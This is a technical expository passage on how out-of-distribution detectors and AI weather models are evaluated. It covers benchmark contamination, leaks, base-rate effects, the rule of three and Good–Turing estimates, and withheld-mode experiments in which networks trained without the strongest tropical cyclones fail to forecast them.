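To test a detector, most researchers train a classifier on one dataset, treat its held-out images as familiar, and treat images from other datasets as new. The detector scores both groups, and the researchers report AUROC or FPR@95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known version of this protocol. For CIFAR-10, it sorts the new datasets into near and far groups by content. For ImageNet, it sorts them by how well detectors had performed on them, because ImageNet's classes are so varied that closeness in meaning is hard to judge.

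In a comparison of about 40 methods, none was best overall. The table shows the AUROC of three of them, including ASH, which prunes the network's internal activity before scoring an image.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
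| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of the three on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. A high rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector for a different kind of data.

OpenOOD was still in wide use in 2026. *probly* takes its near and far ImageNet datasets from it, and *RankOOD* (2026) reports results for 35 earlier methods in near and far groups. An extension for vision-language models, OpenOOD-VLM, appears in *OpenHAIV* (2025). *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD together with two newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD, which contains medical images, and ICONIC-444, which contains industrial ones. Most detectors came with settings chosen for everyday photographs, so the paper searches for new settings on each benchmark. Where the benchmark supplies examples of new inputs, the search uses them,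 but someone preparing for a black swan would have no such examples.

### Familiar objects in the "new" images

The protocol assumes that the new images contain nothing familiar. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by looking through 400 random images from each test set that researchers commonly paired with ImageNet.

| Test set | Images that contain an ImageNet class |
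|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest comes from photographs that happen to include an object from an ImageNet class. One photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted its confidence as a miss. A weaker network mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which the test counted as a successful detection.

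If 59.5% of the Places images contain something familiar, a detector that accepted 95% of all images with familiar objects and flagged everything else would have an FPR@95 of about 57% (0.595 × 95%). Rozumnyi and colleagues report 25.3% for a strong network with the best of 21 detectors. On the same assumption, that detector must have flagged more than half of the Places images with familiar objects, and each of these false alarms improved its score. Contaminated test sets can therefore raise a detector's score for false alarms as well as lower it for correct recognition.

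Contamination may also partly explain why Li and colleagues earlier found that uncertainty scores did no better than guessing on "Striped" texture photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that photographs in this category often show zebras, an ImageNet class, so some of the networks' confidence was probably justified.

Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO to replace these test sets. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. They chose the classes by judgement because, as they point out, nobody can randomly sample the concepts that might turn up in use. They also made simple artificial images, some like the output of a broken camera. Many detectors had trouble with these, especially ones that did well on natural photographs.

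OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet now consists of two datasets, NINCO and SSB-hard. The plain ensemble's near score of 0.783 in *probly* is an average over both.

### New classes and new appearances

Images from another source often differ from the training images in lighting, framing or sharpness, as well as in what they show. A detector can respond to those differences rather than to the new objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two kinds of difference in *ImageNet-OOD*. They took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet comes from, so that the new photographs would look like the old ones. They left out classes that people cannot reliably tell from familiar ones, such as violas, which look like violins.

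Most of the recent progress in detection disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. A version of ASH beat the simple highest-probability score by 5.5 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, but was 0.3 points worse than that score on ImageNet-OOD. No newer method beat the score by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

The detectors also responded more strongly to changes in appearance than to new classes. When Yang and colleagues compared photographs of new objects with sketches of familiar ones, all nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, which means they tended to score the sketches as more unusual. In another example, a classifier was still 98% confident in the right answer after the researchers zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich. But a detector called ViM, which had scored the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the images of new classes, scored the zoomed picture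 as more familiar than only 62% of them.

They then ran the detectors on untrained networks with random parameters. These networks have not learned which images are familiar, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred images more often than ordinary ones and noisy images less often. Someone building an ensemble could run the same check with little compute by measuring how much untrained members disagree. If their disagreement already separates the test images from the familiar ones, a good score after training is weak evidence that the members learned what is familiar.

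One of the small remaining gains came from a detector that uses the network's highest raw score, before conversion to probabilities. It beat the highest-probability score by 0.7 points, but its ranking of the new images hardly changed. The gain came mainly from rating misclassified familiar images as more familiar, which makes the detector worse for a user who wants a warning before the network makes a mistake.

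### Easy cases and hard ones

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of detector. Using one strong network and the best of 21 detectors for each test set, Rozumnyi and colleagues found an FPR@95 of 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% on their own 655 photographs. Their photographs are hard partly because they selected ones that the original labellers had mistaken for an ImageNet class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or a similar instrument.

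These figures are optimistic because a builder has to choose one detector before the new inputs arrive. The best detector was ViM for plants and NECO for ImageNet-OOD.

The same results include a real case in which AUROC and FPR@95 rank the difficulty of two test sets in opposite orders. AUROC was 0.842 on the 655 photographs and 0.833 on an older test set, IN1k-OOD, so the photographs were slightly easier by that measure. But the detectors missed 65.0% of the photographs and only 48.2% of the older set.

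None of this shows how hard a black swan would be to detect, because one could look as different from the training data as an image of static, or like an ordinary scene with one detail changed.

### Leaks, tuning and pretraining

A test can also fail because the "new" inputs were in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case in a test on scanned documents. Memos were supposed to be the new class, and the detector's AUROC was 0.326, much worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the same detector's AUROC was 0.911.

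Balachandran suggests suspecting this kind of leak when a simple classifier with labelled examples of both groups separates the supposedly new class almost perfectly, but every detector without such labels does badly. In 52 constructed cases, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm on the 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard dataset combinations, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to real difficulty rather than a leak. The risk of a leak is greater for builders who make their own test by relabelling one of their classes as new.

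Tuning can also leak information. Zhang and colleagues list several early papers that chose a detector's settings using the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared both in the outliers that some methods trained on and in the test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps the classes apart, but the training outliers and test images can still come from the same source. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, outlier exposure scored 0.883 on the near group, compared with 0.803 for the highest-probability score. The outliers it trained on and one of the two near test sets both came from ImageNet.

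Pretraining makes it harder to establish that an event is absent from the training data. The network that produced the 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD had trained on ImageNet-21K with its labels before its final training on ImageNet. All the classes in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so the network had probably learned many of them.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most large vision-language models. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls tests built on categories absent from the training data "empirically unverifiable" for these models. It instead collects about 40,000 image-object pairs that existing models match poorly, such as those where the object is in the background or has an unusual shape. This tests the models on difficult inputs that are not necessarily new. Miyai's *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* surveys how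 such models have changed the field's definitions and benchmarks.

An ensemble avoids this problem if it starts from random parameters and trains on a known dataset, but not if it starts from somebody else's pretrained network.

### Differences between training runs

A detector's score also depends on the training run. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained networks of the same design several times from different random starts. With a detector called RankFeat, the share of new images missed ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across five runs on the same test set. Accuracy on familiar images did not reveal this variation, ranging only from 74.25% to 74.46% in one group of five ImageNet networks.

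Results for simpler detectors varied less between runs. With the highest-probability score on iNaturalist images, results ranged from 55.7% to 61.0% across the five runs. That five-point gap is still larger than many of the improvements that papers report, and the ranking of two detectors could depend on the run. RankFeat beat another detector on one of three networks and lost to it on the other two.

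Averaging several networks' outputs before applying a detector made the results better and more stable, which is another argument for ensembles. The test still needs to be repeated, because an ensemble of five also depends on its random starts. Zhang and colleagues trained most of their networks three times, but they used only one network per method for full-size ImageNet, so the spread of those results is unknown.

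### Five kinds of shift

Nearly all these tests use new classes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a broader benchmark called BROAD, with twelve datasets that cover five kinds of change from ImageNet:

- objects from new classes
- adversarial images
- synthetic images from image generators
- photographs with severe blur, noise, snow or brightness
- photographs with two ImageNet classes in them, such as a dog next to a cat, for which no single label is right

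The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on one network. The distance detectors measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images.

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
| Distance, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
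| Distance, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 |
| Combination of several scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 |

ViM is excellent at detecting new classes but only slightly better than guessing on adversarial and synthetic images. The distance over all layers is the best detector of corrupted photographs, but it usually scores a photograph of objects from two classes as more familiar than an ordinary one. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors work reliably only on the kinds of unfamiliar input their designers had in mind.

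The last row shows their own method, which calculates several detection scores for each familiar image, learns which combinations of scores are common, and flags images with unusual combinations. It needs no examples of new inputs. On this network, its average over the five kinds was 0.844, compared with 0.776 for the best single detector. On a second, older network, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.719 to 0.739 with the best version of the method.

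Not every image in BROAD needs an alarm. Many users would not want one when a network correctly labels a synthetic picture of a cat, for example. But testing on BROAD gives a better idea of how a detector's performance might change with a kind of surprise nobody planned for than testing on a single new dataset does.

### Ten black swans in a million inputs

Benchmarks usually contain thousands of new images, often about as many as there are familiar ones. In use, black swans are rare by definition, and that changes what a good score means. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, ten of which are black swans, and its alarm detects 95% of black swans with a false alarm rate of 5%. Then

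real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000

Only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. A person checking a hundred alarms a day would find a black swan about once every two months, and would probably stop checking carefully long before finding the first one.

In general, if a share α of inputs are black swans, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then

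share of alarms that are real = α*d* / (α*d* + (1 − α)*f*)

Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal. With the numbers above, this requires a false alarm rate of 9.5/999,990, or about 1 in 100,000.

The original detector scores very well on the usual measures. Its FPR@95 is 5%, compared with 16.9% for the best result on NINCO. Its AUROC is 0.99 if the scores of familiar inputs and black swans follow two bell curves of equal width. FPR@95 doesn't show the problem because it is measured at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%.

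AUROC also hides the problem because it equals the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, and rates below 1 in 100,000 make up only a hundred-thousandth of that range. A detector's performance at those rates can therefore change its AUROC by at most 0.00001. With the two bell curves, the detector catches only about 16% of black swans at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose another detector scores half of all black swans above every familiar input and the other half at random. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches half of the black swans with almost no false alarms.

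How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm they do. Under the assumptions in the written statement for the car's camera, one scene in 100,000 should trigger the alarm, the same rarity as here, and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Count a false alarm as one unit of harm. With no alarm, the car would miss about 10 such scenes in a million, which is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 units. The alarm with a 5% false alarm rate would do about 50,000 units of harm through false alarms and 500 through misses, so the car would be better off without it. If the scores follow the two bell curves, the best threshold has a false alarm rate of about 0.12% and a detection rate of about 60%. The total harm is then about 5,200 units, roughly half that of having no alarm.

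Very low false alarm rates are as hard to test as to calibrate. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, which is too few to show whether a detector meets a standard of 1 false alarm in 100,000.

### Estimating what nobody has observed

The rule of three bounds the miss rate of a detector that has never missed a test event. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%. So if a detector catches all 300 events, its builder can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

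The bound is much weaker for small tests. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. A single miss among the 300 events would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The test events must be independent draws from the population of events that the alarm will face. Three hundred frames from a video of one blizzard are closer to one event than to 300, and after one detection the upper bound on the miss rate is 95%. For black swans, drawing from the right population is the harder requirement. A builder can collect many separate blizzards, but nobody can sample from the population of all black swans, so a perfect score on 300 blizzards bounds the miss rate only for blizzards.

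Related images also make ordinary error margins too narrow. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that with 655 independent images, the standard error of a miss rate is at most 1.95 percentage points. Their images come from 522 classes, so independence is a fair approximation. NINCO has nine times as many images but only 64 classes. The standard error of a 16.9% miss rate on NINCO is between 0.5 and 4.7 points. The lower figure assumes that all the images are independent, and the higher one assumes that the detector either catches or misses each class as a whole and that the classes are equally large.

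The second tool, the Good–Turing estimate, comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

probability of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a company that tests self-driving cars has records of 2,000 incidents in which a driver had to take over. Its engineers sort them into kinds, such as a fallen tree or a horse on the road. Twelve kinds occur exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

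We can see why this works by removing each record in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 1,999. It is missing only if the record was the sole example of its kind, which happens in 12 of the 2,000 trials. A common approximation for the standard error is the square root of *n*₁ + 2*n*₂, divided by the number of observations, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. Here it is √26/2,000, or about 0.25 percentage points.

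If one scene in 10,000 leads to an incident, new kinds of incident should occur in about six scenes in ten million. This gives a partial estimate of α, the share of inputs that are new. The training data otherwise contain almost no information about α. The estimate is partial because it covers only unseen modes that the present process can produce.

The estimate does not show what the new kinds are, how many there are or how much harm they would do. It also assumes that the records are independent and that the process behind them does not change. If ten cars report the same fallen tree, a kind that occurred once appears ten times, and the estimate is too low. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the records. If they list every animal species separately, more kinds will have a single example, and the estimate will be higher than if they use one category for all animals.

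The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three both assume that observations are draws from a fixed process. Taleb's turkey shows what happens when that assumption fails. The turkey is fed every day for a thousand days, then killed for Thanksgiving. Before that day, no kind of day has occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind is zero. The rule of three is more cautious, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% per day. Both are wrong for the day of the slaughter because the butcher chose the date in advance.

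### A test with withheld modes

A builder can recreate part of the problem by removing a known mode from the training data and checking whether the ensemble detects it later. The network then has no examples of the mode, although the builder still knows about it.

1. **Withhold whole modes.** Divide the data by type of event, place or period, and remove every example of the chosen modes. Removing random examples leaves close relatives behind. The withheld modes must also be absent from any pretraining data, the calibration set and the repulsive locations, and the network has to train again from the beginning. Weather researchers have done this by removing the strongest storms from the training record.

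2. **Fix all settings first.** These include the number of members, the disagreement score, the threshold and, for a method like DENN, the weight and width of the penalty. If choosing them requires examples of novelty, use one set of withheld modes for that and keep another set for the final test. Whoever runs the final test should run it once. If the settings change afterwards, those modes have become tuning data.

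3. **Use several unrelated kinds of novelty.** For the car, these might be an animal that the network has no label for, snow over the lane markings and a failing camera. Report each one separately, since an average could hide a kind that the alarm always misses. Test harmless changes such as glare too, and count alarms on those as false.

4. **Repeat the training.** Each repetition needs a new ensemble from new random starts. With six withheld modes, five members and five repetitions, that is 150 networks if each mode has its own training set. Withholding several modes at once is cheaper, but it also removes more of the data that the network would normally have. Report the worst run along with the average.

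5. **Report misses at a false alarm rate the user can bear.** Choose the threshold on familiar data, using conformal p-values for example, and state how many separate events the alarm caught and missed. Give the same figures for a single network and for any simple rule that might do the job, such as an age check for newborns' hospital records.

The people who build the detector should not choose the modes for the final test, because they know its design and may unintentionally pick surprises that it handles well. A second team can choose the modes, keep them secret until the detector's settings are final, and include some that the builders have never discussed. These events can still be black swans to the builders, even though the second team anticipated them.

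## A test with the strongest storms removed from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a withheld-mode test on FourCastNet, a real weather forecasting model. They trained it on a historical record with the strongest tropical storms removed, then used it to forecast storms of that strength.

### Five training records and 25 networks

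FourCastNet is a neural network that takes a global map of 20 atmospheric quantities, such as wind and pressure, and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a forecast for several days. Sun and colleagues took their training maps from the years 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

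The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical storm, the stronger the storm. The test excluded every map in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), along with the two maps before it. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. A storm counted as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. These categories are approximate because ERA5 understates the intensity of the strongest storms.

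A network trained on three quarters of the data might do worse simply because it has fewer examples. As a control, the researchers made another training set of the same size by randomly removing maps without a strong storm. In two further sets, they removed the strong storms of a single ocean basin.

| Training set | Share of maps removed | Forecasts of unseen Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | none | storms intensify, though somewhat too little |
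| Random removal | 25% | about as good as with the full record |
| No strong storms | 25% | pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | about 13% | western Pacific storms all intensify, many to below 970 hPa |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | about 2% | North Atlantic storms all intensify, many to below 970 hPa |

The researchers trained 25 networks, five on each training set from different random starts, so each set has its own five-member deep ensemble. Training one network took about a week on four A100 GPUs. Starting from a published FourCastNet would have taken much less computing, but that network had already been trained on the strong storms.

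The test storms were the 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023. Each of a version's five networks forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting maps to allow for errors in measuring the weather, giving 20 × 5 × 51 = 5,100 forecasts per version. Sun and colleagues did this for two starting times, one day before and one day after the storm's pressure reached 988 hPa.

### Every member misses the storm

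In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. In nearly all forecasts from the full-record and control networks, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All 255 forecasts of Lee from the networks trained without strong storms began with the storm weakening. It then strengthened again very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. In a later article about the experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues put Lee's actual pressure in ERA5 at 960 hPa.

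The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts that started a day before the threshold, the storms strengthened normally at first, then much more slowly from around 988 hPa. In forecasts that started a day after it, the storms weakened towards the range of the training data. Across all 20 storms, no member reached the lowest pressure that occurred. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because their simulations had become unstable and were about to blow up numerically, which makes the resulting range of predictions useless to a forecaster.

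Sun and colleagues call these false negatives the worst type of error, because the model predicts a moderate storm with no sign that anything is wrong. They did not test whether disagreement among the members could serve as an alarm, so the members' spread might still have been unusually wide for these storms. But that spread did not include the actual outcome, and varying the starting maps did not help. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ensembles built from single networks by perturbing their inputs in four ways. The choice of network affected the forecasts much more than how the inputs were perturbed.

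The later forecasts are also easier for a detector to flag. Their starting map already contains a tropical pressure lower than any in the training data, so a simple rule would catch it. A day before the threshold, the starting map is fairly ordinary, and a detector that looked only at the input would probably miss it. Applying the same rule to the predicted maps would hardly help, because the predicted pressures barely fell below the range in the training data.

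The networks might learn that storms stop strengthening near 988 hPa because of how the training data was filtered. Sun and colleagues also removed the two maps before each strong storm, so any storm left in the training data at 990 hPa did not cross the threshold in the next 12 hours. The loss therefore rewarded the networks for predicting that such storms stop strengthening. Real records have the same property, because every storm that came close to the strongest one on record also stopped strengthening there.

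Checking the forecasts against known physics would not have exposed the failure either. Away from the surface, the winds around a tropical storm approximately satisfy

*g* × d*Z*/d*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *V* is the wind speed at distance *r* from the centre, *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *g* is gravity, and *f* represents the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 40 metres per second 100 km from the centre requires *Z* to rise by about 1.8 metres per kilometre outwards. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. Forecasts from the full-record networks were no more consistent with it than those from the networks that had never trained on a strong storm, so an alarm based on this equation would have gone off for both good and bad forecasts.

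Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did, because a storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

### Which storms count as new

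When only one basin's strong storms were missing, the networks did much better. They predicted that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, from both starting times. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks without western Pacific examples did about as well as those with the full record. Their success is somewhat surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned that strong storms happen only in the Atlantic.

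Strong storms outside the tropics did not make up for the missing tropical ones. The reduced training set still had many maps with pressures below 988 hPa at higher latitudes, where large storms are common. But heat from condensing water drives a tropical storm, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and very low pressure there often comes with light winds. The training data therefore included both low pressure and strong wind, but not in the combination and arrangement found in a strong tropical storm.

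A weather event can therefore break a local record without being new to the network. Climate scientists usually define an extreme by comparing one quantity with its history at one place, whereas the networks train on data from the whole globe. An event seems to be new to a network when the training data contain no equally strong event of the same physical kind anywhere in the world. A list of broken records would not identify such events, and neither would a convex hull or a density for each variable separately.

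These findings come from one network design and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but the researchers call this speculation.

### Dubai's record rain

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. ERA5 shows an average of 60 mm in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km box around the city. The highest value for that box in the training data of two newer AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, was 33 mm.

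*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines the forecasts. GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and 41 mm eight days ahead, both well above the local record. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

Sun and colleagues think GraphCast more likely applied what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation, than extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. They also calculated how much small changes to the input at each place on Earth would alter GraphCast's forecast for Dubai, and found that changes almost anywhere had some effect.

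That second piece of evidence is weak because it shows which parts of today's map affect the forecast, not which training examples shaped the network. A network that applies the same weights at every location could transfer what it learned in Florida to Dubai without using any input from Florida. A removal test would show whether this happened, but Sun and colleagues did not run one because retraining GraphCast from scratch is very expensive.

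GraphCast also underpredicted rain amounts that were within the range of its training data, which complicates the evidence against extrapolation. The five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 had about 90 to 100 mm of rain, but GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead. Novelty therefore can't be the whole explanation. Part of it is smoothing. When the exact location is uncertain, training with squared errors favours broad, weak rain, even for familiar storms. Suppose 60 mm falls in one grid cell and the forecast puts it in the next. The squared error is 60² + 60² = 7,200. A forecast of no rain in either cell scores 3,600, and 30 mm in both scores 1,800.

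### Forecasts of broken records

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare AI forecasts with physics-based ones. Only a handful looked at record-breaking events. In the most comprehensive of these, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues used local records from 2018 and 2020. For 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records at grid points on land. GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, were mostly more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based forecast across all weather, but less accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

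Zhang's group attributed this to a limited ability to extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast would underestimate events selected because they turned out to be extreme. Suppose each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single forecast is the predictable part. That forecast averages 2 when the outcome is 4 and 3 when the outcome is 6, so the shortfall grows from 2 to 3 even though no better forecast exists.

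This explains why errors can grow with the margin, but not why the physics-based model did better. In the same example, a forecast that added its own random part to the predictable one would fall short by the same amount on average. For temperature, at least, the ranking seems to depend on which data are used as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020, all three AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model on heat and cold records when compared with ERA5, but larger errors when compared with ECMWF's own starting maps. For the intensity of wind records, the physics-based model had smaller errors with either reference.

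They then tested four newer AI systems that predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond the old local record, penalising both missed records and false alarms. For heat two days ahead in 2022, the AI systems scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. When the threshold was set beyond the record by two standard deviations of the monthly maximum's year-to-year variation, the advantage rose to 55% to 62%.

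Those large figures come mostly from cases in which nothing happened. At that depth there were only 28 grid-cell events, and the physics-based ensemble predicted them about eight times too often. The AI system WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better overall but had an 18% larger error on the 28 events that occurred. Giving fewer false alarms is an improvement, but it doesn't show that a system can foresee extremes. The results for cold records are better evidence, because all four AI systems also did better on the deep cold records that occurred.

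*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, also from October 2026, reaches a similar conclusion for heat. Together, these results make it hard to claim that AI weather models always fail beyond local records. They don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because a heat record in one country may be an ordinary temperature in another, and the training data still included such temperatures.

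### Good hurricane forecasts and an untested limit

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. One of the three was FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, which combines four separately trained networks and produces extra ensemble members by varying each network. FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored.

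FGN's winds were less accurate. FGN and another system, GenCast, tended to underestimate the strongest winds up to intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The spread of the AI ensembles was also miscalibrated. Still, both systems had learned much of the relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

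The US National Hurricane Center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, AFP reported in November 2026 in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. This doesn't contradict the failure of the FourCastNet networks, because current models train on records that include many Category 5 storms. The experiment suggests that current models may fail on storms stronger than any in those records, and a season of accurate forecasts is little evidence that they won't. Average scores are even weaker evidence, because cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If errors at those points doubled from an average level, the global average error would rise by only about 0.5%.

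No one seems to have run the same removal test on the newer global models. Messori and colleagues searched the literature at the end of October 2026 and describe only two such experiments. One is the FourCastNet study. The other, from 2019, used the Lorenz system, three equations that behave chaotically like the weather. A network trained on the whole system reproduced it almost perfectly, but when part of the system was left out of training, the network did very poorly on that part.

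*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from StormGen, a network that generates rainfall rather than forecasting it. Its developers removed from the training data the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still generated storms in the excluded range. However, it received the first part of each storm's rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that an extreme storm is coming without such an instruction.

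### Generating extremes before they happen

Giving rare examples more weight in the loss is a common remedy, but it can't help with gray swans because the training data contains none. Sun and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples from physics-based models, which can produce storms that nobody has observed. However, ordinary simulations rarely produce such extreme events. A once-in-10,000-years heat wave takes about 10,000 simulated years to appear, on average.

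Rare-event sampling finds extreme events with less computation. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of a summer month in a fairly simple climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecast where each simulation was heading. The program copied those heading towards a heat wave and stopped some of the others. The copies count for less in the final statistics, which keeps the probabilities correct. For example, after three doublings, each copy counts as one eighth of a run, which is a probability of 1 in 3,200 if there were 400 runs at the start.

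The method gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years. When Lancelin and colleagues used the AI model alone to generate 50,000 summers, it got the frequency of heat waves wrong even for those that recur on a scale of decades. It was good enough to identify promising simulations, but the physics-based model had to produce the extremes. As they note, the experiment does not show how well that climate model's heat waves match real ones.

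*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) instead starts from a real storm and a chosen outcome. It takes the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and searches for a small change that would turn Fiona into a storm like Sandy, which struck the American east coast in 2012. The search works like training a network, except that it adjusts the starting weather instead of the parameters. The loss measures how far the forecast is from the chosen outcome, with penalties for large changes and unrealistic noise.

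After 1,000 steps, the altered Fiona turned west towards the coast with a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with about 940 hPa for Sandy. The changes to the surrounding atmosphere mattered more than the changes to the hurricane itself. Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes of similar size, and none came close to this result, so it is probably very unlikely, though the method cannot estimate how unlikely. The model's grid points are about 300 km apart, which is much too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

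A plausible disaster scenario can help planners even without a probability. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes an AI model that generates a thousand 66-hour weather sequences ending in the same extreme event, so that emergency managers can examine how it might come about. Some of the sequences may not be physically realistic. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) estimates the size of very rare extremes from AI simulations, and its estimates are reliable only if those simulations imitate real weather well.

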